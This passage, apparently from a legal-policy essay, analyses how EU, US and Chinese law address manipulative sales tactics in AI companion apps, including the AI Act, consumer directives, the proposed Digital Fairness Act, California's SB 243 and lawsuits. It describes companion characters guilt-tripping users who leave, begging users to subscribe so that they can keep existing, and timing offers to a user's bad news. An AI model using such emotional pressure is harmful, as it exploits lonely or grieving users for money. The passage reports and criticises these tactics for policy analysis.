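Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from using AI systems that deploy purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

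For a 2026 report, DIGILAW Clinique (a law clinic at SciencesPo in France) and the European consumer organisation BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and reviewed the laws that apply to them. They concluded that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological damage. That seems to describe the difficulty of proving harm better than it describes the Act, whose preamble mentions psychological health and harms that build up over time. It would still be hard to show that an app had caused one user's slow withdrawal from her friends. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a specific social situation, since the preamble's examples are extreme poverty and belonging to a minority.

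The contented subscriber has suffered no significant harm, so the prohibitions don't protect her, however skilfully the company manipulates her. The report argues that the Act should recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as psychological damage in their own right. That change would help users whose lives had become worse, but it might still not cover a user who manages her dependence comfortably.

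The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Under the last condition, the FTC weighs the benefit of the particular practice, not of the whole product, so a company isn't protected just because its users gain overall. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC charges that confusing buttons in its game Fortnite had led players to make purchases they didn't want. Many of those players loved Fortnite, but they gained nothing from the buttons. In effect, the FTC compares the product with a fairer version of itself. One feature of an app can therefore injure a user who gains 20 dollars a month from the app as a whole.

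Injury is the harder condition to meet. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but that emotional effects won't ordinarily make a practice unfair. So taking three dollars from each of a million users might qualify, but making them feel guilty about leaving a character probably wouldn't. The woman who bought a voice message after bad news about her father would be a poor witness to injury because she was glad to have it.

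American law makes deception easier to challenge because the FTC doesn't have to weigh benefits when a company makes a misleading claim that is likely to affect consumers' decisions. It could object to a false promise of private chats even if users were otherwise delighted with the product.

### Rules about how the company gets the sale

EU consumer law already has a rule that fits the contented user fairly well, because it does not require proof that she ended up worse off. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision that she would not have taken otherwise.

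When authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A father's approaching death is surely grave enough, and a company whose software times an offer to that news can hardly claim it didn't know. The woman's gratitude the next morning wouldn't be a defence, because the rule concerns how the company influenced her decision.

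The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if she doesn't buy. This rule was presumably aimed at doorstep sellers. A companion character has no livelihood, but it makes much the same appeal when it begs a user to subscribe so that it can go on existing.

In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira (2025) argue that the directive should also prohibit addictive interfaces, either as undue influence or under its general ban on unfair practices. The argument is easier to make about companions than about an endless video feed, because a company that controls someone's companion is clearly in a position of power over that person.

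The directive's main weakness is enforcement. National authorities have to build a case against each practice, and the report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC finds the directive too outdated to protect people well online. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes that traders should have to prove that their designs don't exploit users' vulnerability. That seems reasonable for large companion companies, because they can compare what thousands of users buy with and without a character's pleas, while a single user can't tell which version she received.

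None of these rules control the price. Under the EU's separate directive on unfair contract terms, courts generally can't review whether a price is too high for what the consumer gets if the company stated it plainly.

American contract law goes slightly further through the doctrine of unconscionability. A court may refuse to enforce a contract if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay 900 dollars, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most 300. A New York court held the price unconscionable, even though the couple presumably found the freezer useful. The doctrine can therefore apply to a deal that leaves the buyer better off than no deal.

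A legal challenge to the price would rarely help a companion user. Courts seldom strike down a price alone, and a charge of 20 dollars a month instead of 12 would not shock a court. A user who paid 60 dollars when newcomers paid 20 would have a better argument, especially if she couldn't take her companion elsewhere. But she would have to sue over a difference of 40 dollars a month, and many consumer contracts send such disputes to private arbitration.

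The table gives a rough idea of how these rules would apply to three deals from which the user still gains.

| Rule | Voice message sold just after bad news | Price raised from 20 to 60 dollars once she is attached | Pay for a year by Friday or lose the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act prohibitions | very unlikely to apply | very unlikely to apply | very unlikely to apply |
| US unfairness test | unlikely to apply | unlikely to apply | might apply |
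| EU ban on undue influence | probably applies | doubtful | probably applies |
| Unconscionability | very unlikely to apply | might apply, but hard to win | doubtful |

The Friday deadline is the easiest to challenge under the American unfairness test. A user who pays for months she didn't want loses money, she can avoid the loss only by giving up her companion, and the deadline benefits only the company.

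### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

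Under the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", which may be the most important change for companions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains this definition and treats it as a clarification of how the current directive works. Under this definition, a company can't defend a manipulative goodbye by saying that the user didn't buy anything.

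The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would blacklist ten specific practices. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision among them. A character that keeps pleading after a user has refused to buy a coat seems to be making such repeated attempts. A single hint at a secret isn't repeated, but the general ban might still cover it. A court would first have to decide whether a character's words are part of an "interface". If they aren't, companies could move their sales tactics from the buttons into the conversation.

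It is also unclear what counts as a fake notification. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which describes a leaked draft, lists misleading notifications that imply someone has contacted the user. An app that makes advertising look like messages from human strangers plainly fits this description. Seewa AI's automatic "I miss you" email is harder to classify, because the user knows who sent it but may not realize that no person wrote it.

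For addictive features, the proposal mainly requires companies to let users turn them off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the list of such features includes certain AI interactions. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Commission's decision leaves users to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners.

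With an off switch, a user who has thought about her clingy character and likes it can keep it. The switch may also help more than critics expect, since people in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cut their screen time substantially when they could set limits. But turning off a companion's sulking could feel like changing a friend's personality, and the most attached users may be the least willing to do it. The company could avoid this by asking new users on the first day whether they want a character that sulks.

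The proposal's treatment of vulnerability is also uncertain. It would recognise misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as well as disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome the idea that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances, while Domínguez de Olazábal complains that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. Both have a point, because the wording would cover a bereavement but might leave out ordinary loneliness, which lasts much longer and rarely impairs judgement so severely.

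This matters for personalised prices. The proposal would forbid prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find this out, but a companion company may already know it from what its users confide. Whether the rule would protect the attached user who pays 60 dollars and still gains depends on what "harm" means. It would protect her if harm means paying more than she would have paid without profiling, but not if it means ending up worse off than with no app. Legislators could settle this with a one-sentence definition.

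Rules on subscriptions and virtual currency are simpler. Companies could no longer turn a free trial into a paid plan without the user's active agreement. They would have to send reminders before renewals and let users cancel online in a few clicks. Apps that sell virtual currency would also have to show the real-money price of anything users can buy with it. These rules would apply whether or not anyone had suffered harm.

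*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the proposal and another EU bill, the KIDS Act, are the first to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act deals with companions more directly. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. Those restrictions might be sensible for a 12-year-old, but they would take away much of what an adult subscriber pays for.

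### Laws written for companions

The companion laws now in force in the United States deal mostly with disclosure and suicide risk. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

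Most of the other duties in SB 243 concern users the operator knows to be minors. For instance, the operator must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals and suicide protocols. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no rules on emotional upselling, lock-in, training for engagement or price, so a company could triple the subscriber's price and still comply fully.

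New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, a companion's operator must tell users, including adults, that they aren't talking to a human. These reminders should prevent some fraud but will do little about emotional pressure. The budget bill that created the law also requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, which may be a more useful warning for an attached user.

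China has gone further. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft regulation that targeted addiction and other psychological harms. The draft would have barred providers from designing products to create dependence or replace social contact, and required them to let users leave easily. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, and providers are liable if they don't comply, Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. MiniMax's Xingye has almost certainly reached at least one of those thresholds.

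A ban on designing for dependence doesn't require proof that a user is worse off, so it can protect someone who benefits. But a rule about a company's goals is easy to evade, because training for engagement can produce dependence that nobody set as a goal. A rule about a design's foreseeable effects would be harder to evade and would fit the evidence better.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion products. The questions covered how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, with particular attention to children and teenagers. This kind of inquiry is not an accusation of lawbreaking, but it could be valuable because the FTC can use it to obtain the internal tests that outsiders need to tell attachment from enjoyment.

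A complaint to the FTC about Replika comes closest to the subscriber's case. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, alleged that Replika's maker had used deceptive advertising and encouraged emotional dependence. They also alleged that the app promoted paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations and showed users blurred images they had to pay to see. A complaint of this kind doesn't oblige the FTC to act. If the allegations are true, the advertising would be easier to challenge, because the FTC could treat it as deception. To challenge the upgrade promotions, the FTC would have to show that they were unfair, which requires substantial injury.

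Other cases are about different wrongs:

- Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no proper legal basis for using personal data, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The fine had nothing to do with the price or with users' attachment.
- Several families have sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots sexually exploited children, isolated them or contributed to suicides. The company agreed to settle some of these suits in January 2026.
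- Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it had endangered children, and Utah had already made allegations against Snap over My AI.
- In a suit against OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

Some of these suits also allege that companies designed their products to create dependency. If a court accepts that claim, its reasoning could matter for adults. But the plaintiffs base their claims on grave harm, so a win wouldn't establish that the law forbids a company to profit from the dependence of someone whose life is going well.

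### Which rules suit which complaint

Someone who thinks the wrong lies in unfair terms should want rules on price and cancellation more than rules on how warmly a companion behaves. A rule requiring equal prices for old and new users would be the most useful, and a regulator could enforce it without working out a fair price. Easy cancellation would help too, though mainly for people who aren't attached, because a one-click button doesn't make losing a companion less painful.

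If the wrong is profiting from unmet need, the law should limit when and how companies sell. The EU rule against exploiting a misfortune the seller knows about nearly does this already, and regulators could make it much clearer by banning purchases during emotional conversations.

People who accept the argument from consent and benefit can support disclosure, rules against fraud and the right to cancel, since consent depends on all of them. They could accept SB 243's notice that a companion is artificial and New York's notice about algorithmic prices. They would find it harder to accept a ban on characters that plead with users. But if a plea weakens consent enough, they too have a reason to restrict it, at least when there is something to buy.

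The view that the wrong lies in power supports portability and protection against sudden changes. European users already have some of both. Data protection law often lets them get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided and pass it to another company. That should cover a user's own messages, but it may not cover the notes the system has written about her or the settings that determine how a character behaves. A rule meant for companions would include those, in a form that another app could use.

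Another EU directive, on digital content and services, limits changes to a service during a contract. The company needs a valid reason that the contract allows for, and must warn users reasonably in advance if a change would make the service noticeably worse for them. They can then usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version. Ending the contract offers little to someone who wants her companion back, though it is a good remedy for someone whose accounting software has got worse. The law could therefore require companies to keep the old version of a companion app running for a few months after announcing a change.
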